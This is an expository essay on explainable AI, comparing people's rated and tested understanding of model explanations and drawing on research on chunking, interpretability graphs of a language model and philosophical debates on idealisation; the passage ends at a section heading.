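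| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations significantly increased (in the statistical sense) how well the online group felt they understood the model. By the end, though, the group's average rating was lower than before they saw any explanation. Between exploring the explanations and the end of the procedure, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group lowered their rating.

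The test results suggest they had reason to. Six questions asked which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall in, and two asked people to pick the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers out of eight. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, both only slightly better than guessing.

Writing an explanation lowered the ratings only in the moderated group. That group spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 minutes for the online group, and had also spent more than twice as long exploring the table. Chromik and colleagues think that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people willing to put in the effort. Most of the online group noticed nothing wrong until they saw their results.

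Six people in the moderated group thought aloud as they worked. All six realised that the factors interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some inferred a rule from a few borrowers, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another factor, such as gender, also played a part. This mistake is easy to make with Shapley values, because they don't show interactions.

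The explanations may have helped people a little, but less than people felt they had. The experiment can't rule this out, because everyone who took the test had seen them. It is also unclear how inflated the initial ratings were. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the factors, and a person could understand that and still choose the wrong range for a particular borrower.

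### Why ratings fall

People tend to rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it, and the usual account is that explaining it exposes gaps in what they know about it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this account by asking people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the others. Across three preregistered experiments, explaining one thing led people to report knowing less about unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms.

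Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may generalise from one failure and become more modest about everything. Someone might then rate their knowledge of snow lower after thinking about zippers, even though zippers can't reveal a gap in what they know about snow. So a lower rating doesn't prove that someone has found a particular gap in their understanding.

Meyers and colleagues also point out that people tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves than the second time, even if nothing happens in between. In two of their experiments, they therefore included groups who explained nothing. Chromik and colleagues had no such group, so this tendency might account for part of the early drop among people with a moderator. It can't easily account for the online results, where ratings first rose, then hardly changed through two more rounds, and fell only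 after people saw their scores.

Ratings can also fall when knowledge stays the same. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) showed trainee primary school teachers in Germany a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. Afterwards, 88 of them had 30 minutes to apply its four main points to new examples, such as a car driving up a hill, while 96 did no further work. The first group's rating of its own understanding fell from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale. The second group's rating was 3.59 after the video. Yet the two groups scored about the same on a knowledge test, with 49% and 50% correct.

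The exercise made people's beliefs somewhat more accurate. The correlation between belief and test score was 0.36 in the group that did it and 0.21 in the group that only watched. Even in the first group, beliefs accounted for only about 13% of the variation in scores. Among the half of each group who knew least, belief and score were not significantly correlated. Some of the statements that people rated changed after the exercise, and the new wording may have contributed to the fall in their ratings.

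### Do people prefer simple explanations?

Whether people prefer explanations with few factors depends on what is being explained, so designers can't assume the ratings are likely to be biased in a particular direction.

The best-known evidence that people prefer simple explanations comes from Tania Lombrozo's *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007). She asked people to diagnose aliens that had two symptoms. Either one disease caused both symptoms, or two diseases each caused one. When the explanations did not differ in any other way, people preferred the single disease.

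Lombrozo then tested cases in which the simpler explanation was less probable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the single disease affects one alien in 1,000, while each of the other two independently affects one in 25. Both of the other diseases will occur together in one alien in 625, so the two-disease explanation is 1.6 times as likely. Lombrozo found that a slight advantage like this was not enough, and that the evidence had to favour the two diseases disproportionately before people would choose them. People who settled on an unlikely single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was. People could overcome their preference for the simpler explanation when the information about probability clearly favoured the more complex one.

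In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (2017), Zemla, Sloman and colleagues found instead that readers preferred explanations that named more causes. Simplicity did not predict which explanations readers thought were good. People had written the explanations for each other online, many of them on a Reddit forum where users ask for simple answers to difficult questions. Zemla and colleagues propose that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

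Some evidence of this comes from machine learning too. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2020), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim collected about 3,000 judgements of how plausible people found rules learned from data. They found no strong preference for short rules, and a weak preference for longer ones on some topics. They connect this with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than one of its parts. An extra condition can make a rule sound better informed, even though the rule then applies to fewer cases.

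Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They argue that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely before considering the facts, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts well. The balance depends on the system. People favoured simple explanations more strongly when causes always produced their effects than when chance played a part, and more strongly for physical systems than for social ones. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory Preferences for Complexity Matching*, argue that people also expect an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains.

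This account would explain why people accept one disease as the cause of two symptoms but want several causes for a war. It also suggests that a two-factor summary might seem right for a thermostat but too simple for a model that predicts crime, even if both summaries were equally faithful. None of these studies tested that comparison, and in most of them people judged which explanation was better or more likely to be true. A person could reasonably think that a long explanation is more likely to be true and still learn more from a short one.

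People who can choose the amount of detail may not choose well either. In Kleinberg and Marsh's study, those who asked for the most complex diagrams made worse decisions than those who asked for the basics.

### Longer answers from language models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured how the length of a language model's explanations affects people's confidence in its answers. People read the model's answers and explanations, then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

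Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence helped people estimate its accuracy more closely and better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. So people could use an explanation's wording to judge accuracy when the wording was informative, but they also responded to length when it was unrelated to accuracy.

This is confidence in an answer, which is different from a person's belief that they understand a subject, but a reader might be wrong about both. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they think its source has authority, and may believe they know something because they can easily look it up or ask an AI.

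### Ratings as evidence

Chromik and colleagues' online participants rated their understanding significantly higher after seeing the explanations than before. Once they had seen their test results, they rated the explanations much less favorably. Satisfaction ratings alone therefore can't show that a summary has improved understanding. Showing that requires a test on new cases and a comparison group.

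Ratings are still worth collecting because they can show that people dislike an explanation enough to stop using it and, together with test scores, that people are overconfident. Confidence in a model is also worth measuring, but it is not the same as good judgement. For example, the two-factor apartment formula gave people slightly more confidence than the hidden eight-factor one, but their estimates were no better.

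Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, measured both rated and tested understanding in a preregistered randomised trial with 271 people. Each participant saw how five imaginary friends had rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5, and which restaurant a program recommended to the group. The program used one of three rules:

- **Additive:** choose the restaurant with the highest total rating.
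- **Least misery:** choose the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest.
- **Approval voting:** choose the restaurant with the most ratings above 3.

A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw a one-sentence explanation, and a third saw the sentence and a bar chart of the ratings. After six practice cases, everyone answered six questions. In two they predicted a recommendation, in two they said what change would alter a recommendation, and in two they judged whether a recommendation was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

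| Explanation | Predict | Change | Find errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 52 | 82 |
| Sentence | 81 | 54 | 91 |
| Sentence and chart | 74 | 53 | 84 |

Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on test scores (*p* = 0.23) or on how well people thought they understood the program (*p* = 0.10). People who saw only the sentence did slightly better than the others, getting about 75% correct overall compared with 69% for people who saw no explanation. Waterschoot and Tintarev chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a real difference this small.

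The researchers think the most likely reason for the result is that people already had enough information. Everyone could see all the ratings and had watched the program make six choices. The control group's high scores support this. With a larger or more opaque model, people would be less likely to work out the rule for themselves, so an explanation might matter more.

In this trial, the explanations made little difference to either people's ratings of their own understanding or their test results, but the two measures don't always match. Waterschoot and Tintarev cite a review by Rong and colleagues, which found that explanations of models increase people's sense of understanding but have mixed effects on their test performance.

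The two measures also gave different results for the three rules. People with the least-misery rule scored significantly higher on the test than people with approval voting, but did not rate their understanding significantly higher. People with the additive rule rated their understanding significantly higher than people with approval voting, but did not score significantly higher on the test. The wording of the explanations probably doesn't account for the test result, because people with approval voting were told the exact rule, while people with least misery were told only that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant.

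## Can grouping and other aids replace leaving factors out?

People may be able to use an explanation with more than four factors even if they can relate only about four things at once. Estate agents handle dozens of facts about a building, and doctors handle long medical records, by recognising familiar groups of facts, writing things down, and working on one part of a problem at a time. If readers of an explanation can do the same, dropping factors may remove information they could have used.

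The main objection to the argument from memory limits is that grouping and other aids can make it unnecessary to leave factors out. This objection holds for experts and for some kinds of model, but the aids are harder to provide than it implies.

### What chess masters remember

The classic evidence for grouping comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from the middle of real games to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The players looked at each position for five seconds and tried to rebuild it from memory. Of about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three remembered only a few, and the master did no better than the others.

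The master seems to have recognised arrangements he had seen many times, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each one as a unit, rather than simply having a better memory. Chase and Simon timed the players to find these units, or chunks. When players copied a position that stayed in view, they usually paused for less than two seconds between pieces they had taken in at a single glance, so they treated a longer pause during recall as the start of a new chunk. The master's chunks were larger than the other players', as expected, but he also recalled more of them, which doesn't fit the idea that everyone holds about the same number.

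Later experiments corrected this account. Neil Charness reported in 1976 that skilled players remembered a position almost as well when they had to do another task before recalling it. If they had been keeping the chunks active in working memory, the other task should have pushed many of them out. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed experiments with random positions and found that strong players usually remember those slightly better too. In 1998, they repeated the original experiments on a computer screen and found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. One possible reason is that he had to pick up real pieces and could hold only a few at a time.

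Gobet and Simon proposed that chess masters also know larger patterns called templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary from game to game. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) describes this proposal as an extension of Chase and Simon's theory. If the proposal is right, experts get around the limit on working memory partly by storing new information directly in long-term memory.

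Real chunking has an advantage over dropping or merging factors because it keeps the details. A chess master who remembers a castled king and its pawns as one unit can still put every pawn on its square.

However, chunks take a long time to build. Researchers in the 1970s estimated that a chess master knows 10,000 to 100,000 patterns, and Simon and Chase thought that nobody became a grandmaster in less than about ten years. A doctor who uses the same model every day might learn its common patterns, but a patient or loan applicant who sees a single explanation will not. Even an expert's chunks may be of little use if a model combines familiar factors in unfamiliar ways, just as the master's knowledge helped him very little when the pieces stood on random squares.

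### One part at a time

Herbert Simon described another way to cope with complexity in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, where parts in the same group affect each other strongly but the groups affect each other only weakly.

His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Inside, good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. To use invented figures, suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, while a difference between two rooms halves every ten hours. After one hour, an 8-degree difference between the cubicles has shrunk to about 0.1 degrees, but an 8-degree difference between the rooms is still about 7.5 degrees.

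Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next hour can therefore ignore the other rooms. The other rooms matter over a week, but only through their average temperatures, because the temperature within each room will have evened out long before then. Simon concluded that each group in such a system behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run.

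Grouping can make an explanation much easier to follow. Suppose a price formula has nine factors in three groups: the apartment, the building and the neighbourhood. The three factors in each group interact to produce a score, and the three scores determine the price. A reader never has to relate more than four variables at once, either three factors and a score or three scores and the price. This is within the limit that Halford and colleagues proposed, and the explanation still includes all nine factors.

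Grouping works only if a group's score carries everything about the group that matters to the rest of the model. If the value of a terrace depends on how noisy the street is, a reader can't tell how the apartment affects the price without knowing about the neighbourhood. Many weak interactions can also add up. Nine factors form 36 pairs, of which nine lie within the groups and 27 run between them. If each of those 27 interactions changes the price by only $1,000, ignoring them all could make the price wrong by up to $27,000. Sometimes neither part is informative alone, as with the lender who approves people who answer yes to exactly one of two questions.

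Simon thought that many complex systems in nature and society are nearly decomposable, but he recognised that people might think so because they understand only systems of that kind. If other kinds exist, he wrote, working out their behaviour might take more memory and calculation than people can manage. A trained neural network need not have separable parts, so researchers have to find out whether a particular one can be understood this way.

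### Keeping results in view

People can also do some of the work on paper or on a screen. A four-way interaction, the kind that Halford's participants found so hard, has 16 bars to compare if each factor has two values. Someone can subtract the bars in pairs to get eight differences, subtract those in pairs to get four, then two, then one. That takes 15 subtractions, each involving only two numbers.

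With a pencil, the person can calculate the interaction correctly, but the result is a single number, and they may still not know what it means for which cake to choose. An aid can therefore improve simulation more than understanding in Lipton's strict sense, where a person considers the whole model at once.

Outside aids seem to help people get answers. Participants in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study did better when a decision tree stayed in view, and those in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study handled 32 concepts about as well as eight when a computer added up the weights.

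Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, makes a larger claim about people who analyse data by chatting with an AI. As the conversation scrolls, earlier charts and settings disappear, and the user has to remember them. Reddy measures the resulting overload as:

overload = *m* − *v* − *W*, or zero if that is negative

Here *m* is the number of items the user needs to reason correctly, *v* is the number that stay visible, and *W* is the capacity of working memory, which Reddy sets at about four. If a task needs eight items and a chat window shows one, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. A permanent panel that raised the number of visible items to four would reduce the overload to zero.

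These figures are illustrations, and Reddy presents the effect on errors as a hypothesis for others to test. There is reason to doubt that the formula applies generally, because it implies that overload disappears when everything is visible. Halford's participants could see every bar in their graphs and still did no better than chance on five-way interactions. A panel saves people from remembering items but may do little to help them relate those items. Reddy's panel is most likely to help when a user's main problem is remembering which filters are on.

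### Detail on request

Another option is to keep all the detail but show only a little at first, which interface designers call progressive disclosure. Nielsen's *Progressive Disclosure* traces the classic evidence to a 1984 study in which John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM blocked a word processor's advanced functions for new users. Springer and Whittaker (2018) report in *Progressive Disclosure* that hiding advanced controls this way led people to make fewer errors at first and learn the system more effectively. But learning to use a word processor is different from understanding how a model reaches its outputs.

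Springer and Whittaker studied explanations with a program called the E-meter, which rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. It used a linear formula with weights for 600 words. One version showed only a meter with the overall rating. The other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating, so people could see much more of how the program worked.

The analysis covered 74 people who wrote about emotional experiences with both versions. Before trying them, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, exactly half preferred each version, and people trusted the two about equally. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, but a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload. The study therefore gives little direct support to the idea that the extra detail overloaded people, although the researchers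 note that a more sensitive measure might have shown a difference.

Hiding the detail also misled some people. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain meter said it took the whole text into account rather than single words. This was false, because both versions used the same formula. Others turned against the coloured words after seeing mistakes in them, though the plain meter made the same mistakes without showing them. One person had written "isolated" to express their most negative thought, and the program marked it as unimportant.

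In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students and analysed ten of the interviews. Half had seen the colours as they wrote, while the rest could reveal them afterwards by pressing a button. Some said only the most emotional words should be coloured. Several were confused when most of the coloured words were green but the meter was slightly negative, because they assumed every word counted equally. One of them worked out that a few words, such as "upset", counted much more. Another student pressed the button, saw the coloured words, and wanted to press it again to learn why the program worked that way.

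The researchers therefore proposed an explanation in stages. The E-meter would first show the overall rating, then a one-sentence explanation, then the few words that mattered most, and then the rest. Further presses could describe the data and the model. Karolczak and Stefanowski have a similar plan for tables of data, in which people first compare a case with a typical pattern and examine individual features only if something looks wrong.

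Both are design proposals. Springer and Whittaker did not compare the full sequence with an explanation that shows everything at once, and they measured preferences and trust rather than how well people could predict the ratings. In a later study, they found that people were more likely to consult the details, and felt they gained more insight from them, while forming an idea of how the system worked. This suggests people use extra detail when they have a reason to.

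Progressive disclosure also relies on people knowing when to ask for more. Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simple feedback that hides possible errors at first, because it helps them form a working idea of the system. That might make people more willing to use the E-meter, where mistakes do little harm. But a doctor who sees nothing wrong with a medical model's output has no reason to ask for the hidden detail, even though it might have shown her an error.

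### Learning factors by moving them

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use all of a model's factors together. A generative model turns a few numbers into something larger, such as a picture. Participants saw two pictures and a slider for each number, and had to move the sliders until one picture matched the other. The screen always showed how closely the pictures matched, so people didn't have to remember the effect of their last move.

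In one test, the pictures were simple shapes and every model had five factors. The best model's factors were the shape's type, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. A second model, a standard autoencoder, had learned its factors by compressing and rebuilding pictures. Each of its sliders changed several things at once. A third, a variational autoencoder, had learned factors that were somewhat less mixed together. Ross and colleagues repeated the test with curves made from a straight line and a wave. Fifteen people tried all three models in each test, and the table shows how many of the problems they solved.

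| Model, each with five factors | Shapes | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that match how the pictures were made | 75% | 83% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% |
| Standard autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

The number of factors was the same in every case, so it can't explain why people solved five times as many shape problems with one model as with another. People who understood the sliders could set them one after another, while those who didn't mostly moved a slider back and forth and watched the agreement score. One participant said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

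Ross and colleagues then varied the number of factors, using models of handwritten digits. With the standard autoencoder, people solved 38% of problems with five factors and 35% with ten. With a second model, which had a separate control for which digit to draw, they solved 73% and 71%. Neither drop was close to statistically significant. But in a smaller study, with five students per group, students felt they understood the second model's factors less well when there were ten.

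The figure for the standard autoencoder with ten factors also overstates how well people did, because Ross and colleagues left out anyone who failed all seven problems. Only 42% of the people who tried this model remained, compared with 88% for the better model with ten factors. More factors may therefore do more harm when the factors are confusing, but this is uncertain with 15 people per group.

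They also tested the factors one at a time. People saw examples of what a single factor did, then judged whether it was low, medium or high in a new picture. This test did not reliably separate the clear models from the confusing ones. With the curves, people who saw examples scored higher on the standard autoencoder (81%) than on the model with the true factors (65%), apparently because they could match pictures by eye without understanding the model. So a person can do well on questions about each part of a model and still be unable to use the parts together.

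Ross and colleagues expect their task to become overwhelming with many tens or hundreds of factors. They suggest letting people label or group the sliders. Participants could label sliders in the digit experiments, but no experiment compared grouped sliders with ungrouped ones. Ross and colleagues also suspect that people can't understand a model with 100 factors unless only a few of them matter at a time.

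### Grouping the parts of a language model

The most ambitious use of grouping is in research on language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic developed to show how a model arrives at its next word. The researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model using features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph. Each node in the graph is an active feature, a piece of the prompt, a possible output or an unexplained error, and each connection shows how strongly one node affects another.

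Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers first prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that most affect the output. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers report how the result depends on the amount of pruning for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for.

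| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even the smallest of these graphs, which already leaves out a good deal, has far more nodes than anyone can relate to each other at once. The researchers therefore merge nodes by hand into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, for example, the model had to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers merged the three features into one supernode.

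Grouping therefore comes after leaving things out and does not replace it. The groups also apply only to the prompt in question, since the differences between those three features might matter in another text. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways to form groups, but none covered all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge that. They also did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because they deliberately left out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that recognise a maths problem.

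Their study of addition shows how useful the result can be. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, calculates 36 + 59, one group of features works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the answer. The two paths combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, changing only the last digit. This is close to what Simon meant by near-decomposability, at least for this narrow task.

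The connections between features are much less clear across all kinds of text. Millions of features share the same channel through the network, so nearly all of them are technically connected, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got a clear picture of addition partly by looking only at features that are active on addition problems.

Anthropic's researchers estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and their published examples are successes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available to others, with the warning that the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work.

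Ameisen and colleagues mainly checked their graphs by altering features in the original model and comparing the effects with what the graphs implied. The results were broadly consistent, but these checks measure a graph's fidelity, not what a reader learns from it. Researchers could measure learning by giving people a diagram with or without the groups and asking them to predict the effect of a change. The addition example suggests that this test would be hard. Suppressing the 6 gave the last digit of 9 + 9, so a reader might expect suppressing the 9 to give the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91.

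## Can an explanation that is partly false still give understanding?

An estate agent might price houses with a thirty-input formula but describe it to a client as "$1,000 per square foot plus $50,000 per bathroom." Taken literally, her description means that the other 28 inputs add nothing to the price. This is false, and would still be false if she chose the two factors more carefully. Rudin treats this kind of falsehood as a reason to use simple models instead of summaries of complex ones. But physics teachers have long explained the world with equations they know to be false, and their students seem to learn something from them.

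An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood that scientists keep in a model or explanation because it aids understanding. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, it makes an explanation unsound, not just incomplete. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Tube map, which shows the tunnels as neat lines though they are rarely straight. The agent also idealises if she presents the two-term formula as the way to work out a price.

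### A law that no gas obeys exactly

Philosophers usually discuss idealisation using the ideal gas law:

*PV* = *nRT*

In the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. The law explains why a balloon swells as it rises into thinner air. Physicists derive it from two false assumptions, that molecules take up no space and that they do not attract each other.

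How much the ideal gas law's simplifications matter depends on the conditions. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 24.6 litres, the law gives a pressure of 1.00 atmosphere. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of molecules, gives about 0.4% less. For the same gas in half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 39.

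### Why keep a falsehood?

Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, an essay about his 2008 book of the same name, takes understanding to be "a matter of knowing correct scientific explanations". He thinks an idealised explanation, such as one that uses the ideal gas law, can still be correct about every factor that makes a difference to what it explains, because its falsehoods concern only the other factors.

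To find what made a difference to an event, Michael Strevens starts with its full causal history and removes details as long as the rest still guarantees the event. If Rasputin survived poison and then drowned in a river, the poison does not belong in an explanation of his death. A physicist could likewise leave out the attraction between molecules when it makes no difference to what is being explained. Setting the attraction to zero goes further than leaving it out, and is so obviously false that an informed reader will take it as a sign that the attraction doesn't matter.

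Whether a factor makes a difference also depends on how precisely we describe the result. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, uses Strevens's ideas to recommend leaving out factors that affect a quantity's exact value but not its rough value. In the large container, attraction changes the third digit of the pressure, but the pressure is still about one atmosphere.

Catherine Elgin is more tolerant of falsehood. In *True Enough* (2004), she calls models like the ideal gas "felicitous falsehoods", which are useful because they exemplify features they share with the facts, much as a paint sample displays a wall's colour without matching its size or texture. Such a model only has to be true enough for its purpose. A theory that contains a falsehood still has testable consequences, and evidence can count against it, so not every falsehood is acceptable.

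Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, argues that if understanding required every statement to be true, much of modern science would provide no understanding. Nawar (2021) separates two claims that Elgin opposes. The first is that some state tied to truth, such as knowledge, is the basic epistemic value, and the second is that belief should aim at truth. The second seems easier to reconcile with the gas law, since a physicist can use the law without believing that the molecules it describes exist.

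Angela Potochnik's book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) comes closest to the argument from memory limits. She holds that most things scientists study have far too many causes for anyone to grasp at once, so scientists idealise to pick out one causal pattern at a time. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes her example of vampire bats, which must feed every night and give regurgitated blood to bats that have failed to find any. Biologists show how this sharing could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game in which each bat does better in the long run if both share. The model has an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

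Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, so Strevens's justification doesn't apply here. Biologists set these factors aside because including them would make the pattern harder to see. Potochnik argues that philosophers should emphasise such benefits of departing from the truth.

On Strevens's view, the estate agent can ignore the age of the boiler if it never changes the price by more than a trivial amount. On Potochnik's view, she could also ignore the floor, even if it adds a lot to the price, to show the client how size affects the price.

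### Does the truth do all the work?

*Non-Factive Understanding* (Doyle, Egan and colleagues) uses "non-factivists" for people who think that radical departures from the truth don't always prevent understanding. "Quasi-factivists" can accept mistakes about minor details but think a person must be right about the central factors to understand. Both sides cite the ideal gas law in support.

The quasi-factivists' best argument is that a physicist can learn what the gas law teaches without the falsehood. Sullivan describes how. Statistical mechanics gives a longer equation, which a physicist can extend to any precision:

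*PV*/*nRT* = 1 + *B*(*n*/*V*) + *C*(*n*/*V*)² + …

The ideal gas law keeps only the first term, 1, and the later terms correct for interactions between molecules. For the carbon dioxide in the large container, the first correction is about −0.004 and the next is less than a hundred-thousandth. A physicist can therefore learn that interactions hardly matter by calculating their effect, without assuming that it is zero. The false assumption saves effort, but the understanding seems to come from the fact that the corrections are small. Sullivan still thinks the idealisation is worth keeping, because it makes clear that interactions are irrelevant, while the more accurate equation obscures this.

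*Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* makes the stronger claim that many real regularities show up only under idealising assumptions. If so, the false assumptions are needed to see those regularities, not just to save effort. But even this defence depends on the regularity being real, so neither side's position justifies designing an explanation that is wrong about the pattern it is supposed to show.

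Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, suggests a way to avoid the dispute. The ideal gas law is exactly true of a gas whose molecules are points that don't interact. If scientists treat these idealisations as conditions on where the law applies, the idealisations no longer make it false. The agent could do the same by saying that her two-factor formula comes within 5% of the full one for apartments below the tenth floor. If she has checked this, her statement is true, and the client also learns which apartments the summary covers.

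A partly false explanation can give understanding most easily when its false parts are separate from its true ones. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models don't divide into accurate parts that matter and inaccurate parts that don't. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* proposes that distorted models can still explain because physically different systems often show the same large-scale behaviour.

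A summary of a machine learning model can be false about the factors that matter most. Suppose a lender asks two questions and approves people who answer yes to exactly one. A summary that gives each question its own weight misses how the two answers combine. Because this error concerns the central factors, a quasi-factivist would reject the summary, and Strevens's defence wouldn't help.

### Understanding as compression

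*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) argues that one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. What counts as useful depends on the context. She needs both the description and a mental process for generating the information from it.

He measures a description like this:

total length = length of the general rule + length of the details, given the rule

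Someone who wants to remember a million alternating 0s and 1s needs only the rule "they alternate" and the first digit. If three digits break the pattern, she also has to remember where they are. A person who compresses a price formula would similarly remember a rough rule and a few exceptions.

A description gives understanding only if a person can work out the details from it. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". Most people find a system with only this symbol harder to understand than one with several. Wilkenfeld describes a student who memorised a whole proof about such a system for an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been unable to continue, whereas an experienced logician can rebuild a proof from its main idea and a few general methods. Wilkenfeld also argues that someone who knows only which button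 starts a prediction program does not understand much.

Wilkenfeld's account differs from Suzuki and Wang's proof, which measures the length of a program that a computer can run. By his standard, a summary that only a computer can expand gives readers little understanding, however short it is.

One participant in Popowski and colleagues' experiment is a harder case. She predicted her algorithm's rankings by putting shorter posts first, although it ranked posts by likes and similar counts. Her rule was short, and she could use it to make mostly correct predictions. But it seems wrong to say she understood the algorithm better than someone who knew what it measured but predicted its rankings less well.

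Wilkenfeld can reply that his definition requires an accurate description, but he is willing to drop that requirement if persuaded that understanding doesn't need truth. He would then have to rely on context. The participant's rule was good enough for ordering the posts in front of her, but it would mislead her about how a post would move after gaining a thousand likes. Either reply deals with the case, but it does so by relying on accuracy or the choice of questions, not on the explanation's shortness.

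Wilkenfeld himself discusses another awkward case, in which a simple curve with three coefficients roughly fits 22 measurements. To reproduce the measurements exactly, a person has to remember the three coefficients and 22 errors, or 25 numbers in all. If a more complicated curve with 11 coefficients happens to pass through every point, it is the shorter description. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve gives more understanding of those 22 measurements alone. The simple one gives a better understanding of their place in the wider world, because it predicts new measurements better. A designer who tests a summary only on the cases used to produce it could likewise choose one that fits those cases but predicts new ones less well.

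### Fleisher's defence of simplified explanations

Fleisher applies the debate about idealisation to methods such as LIME, which approximates a complex model with a few weights. He answers what he calls the rationalisation objection:

1. The explanation uses a different calculation from the model.
2. It doesn't always match the model's outputs.
3. An explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

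Critics conclude that such explanations give what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has both faults and still helps people understand gases.

Fleisher then looks for signs that a falsehood is an idealisation rather than a mistake. The falsehood should make the explanation simple enough to grasp. It may also flag irrelevant factors by giving them an obviously false value, such as zero, or leave out some real causes to focus attention on a pattern the reader cares about. He treats these signs only as evidence. Anyone can invent a simple, false model, so the explanation must also succeed in the usual ways, for example by making good predictions, and the reader must be able to use its causal information.

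His best example is a classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background, which happened to appear with wolves in the training data. The LIME explanation represents the classifier as adding up weighted parts of the picture, which is not how the classifier works. It also greys out the animal, as if the animal had no influence. Yet a developer who sees the explanation can predict that the classifier will make mistakes on photographs of wolves without snow or huskies with snow, and can test this.

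Fleisher argues only that no objection in principle rules out understanding from such methods, and he admits that successful uses may be rare. Different methods often rank different factors as the most important for the same decision. The abstract of his 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, calls this disagreement one of the methods' biggest problems.

### What makes an idealisation deceptive?

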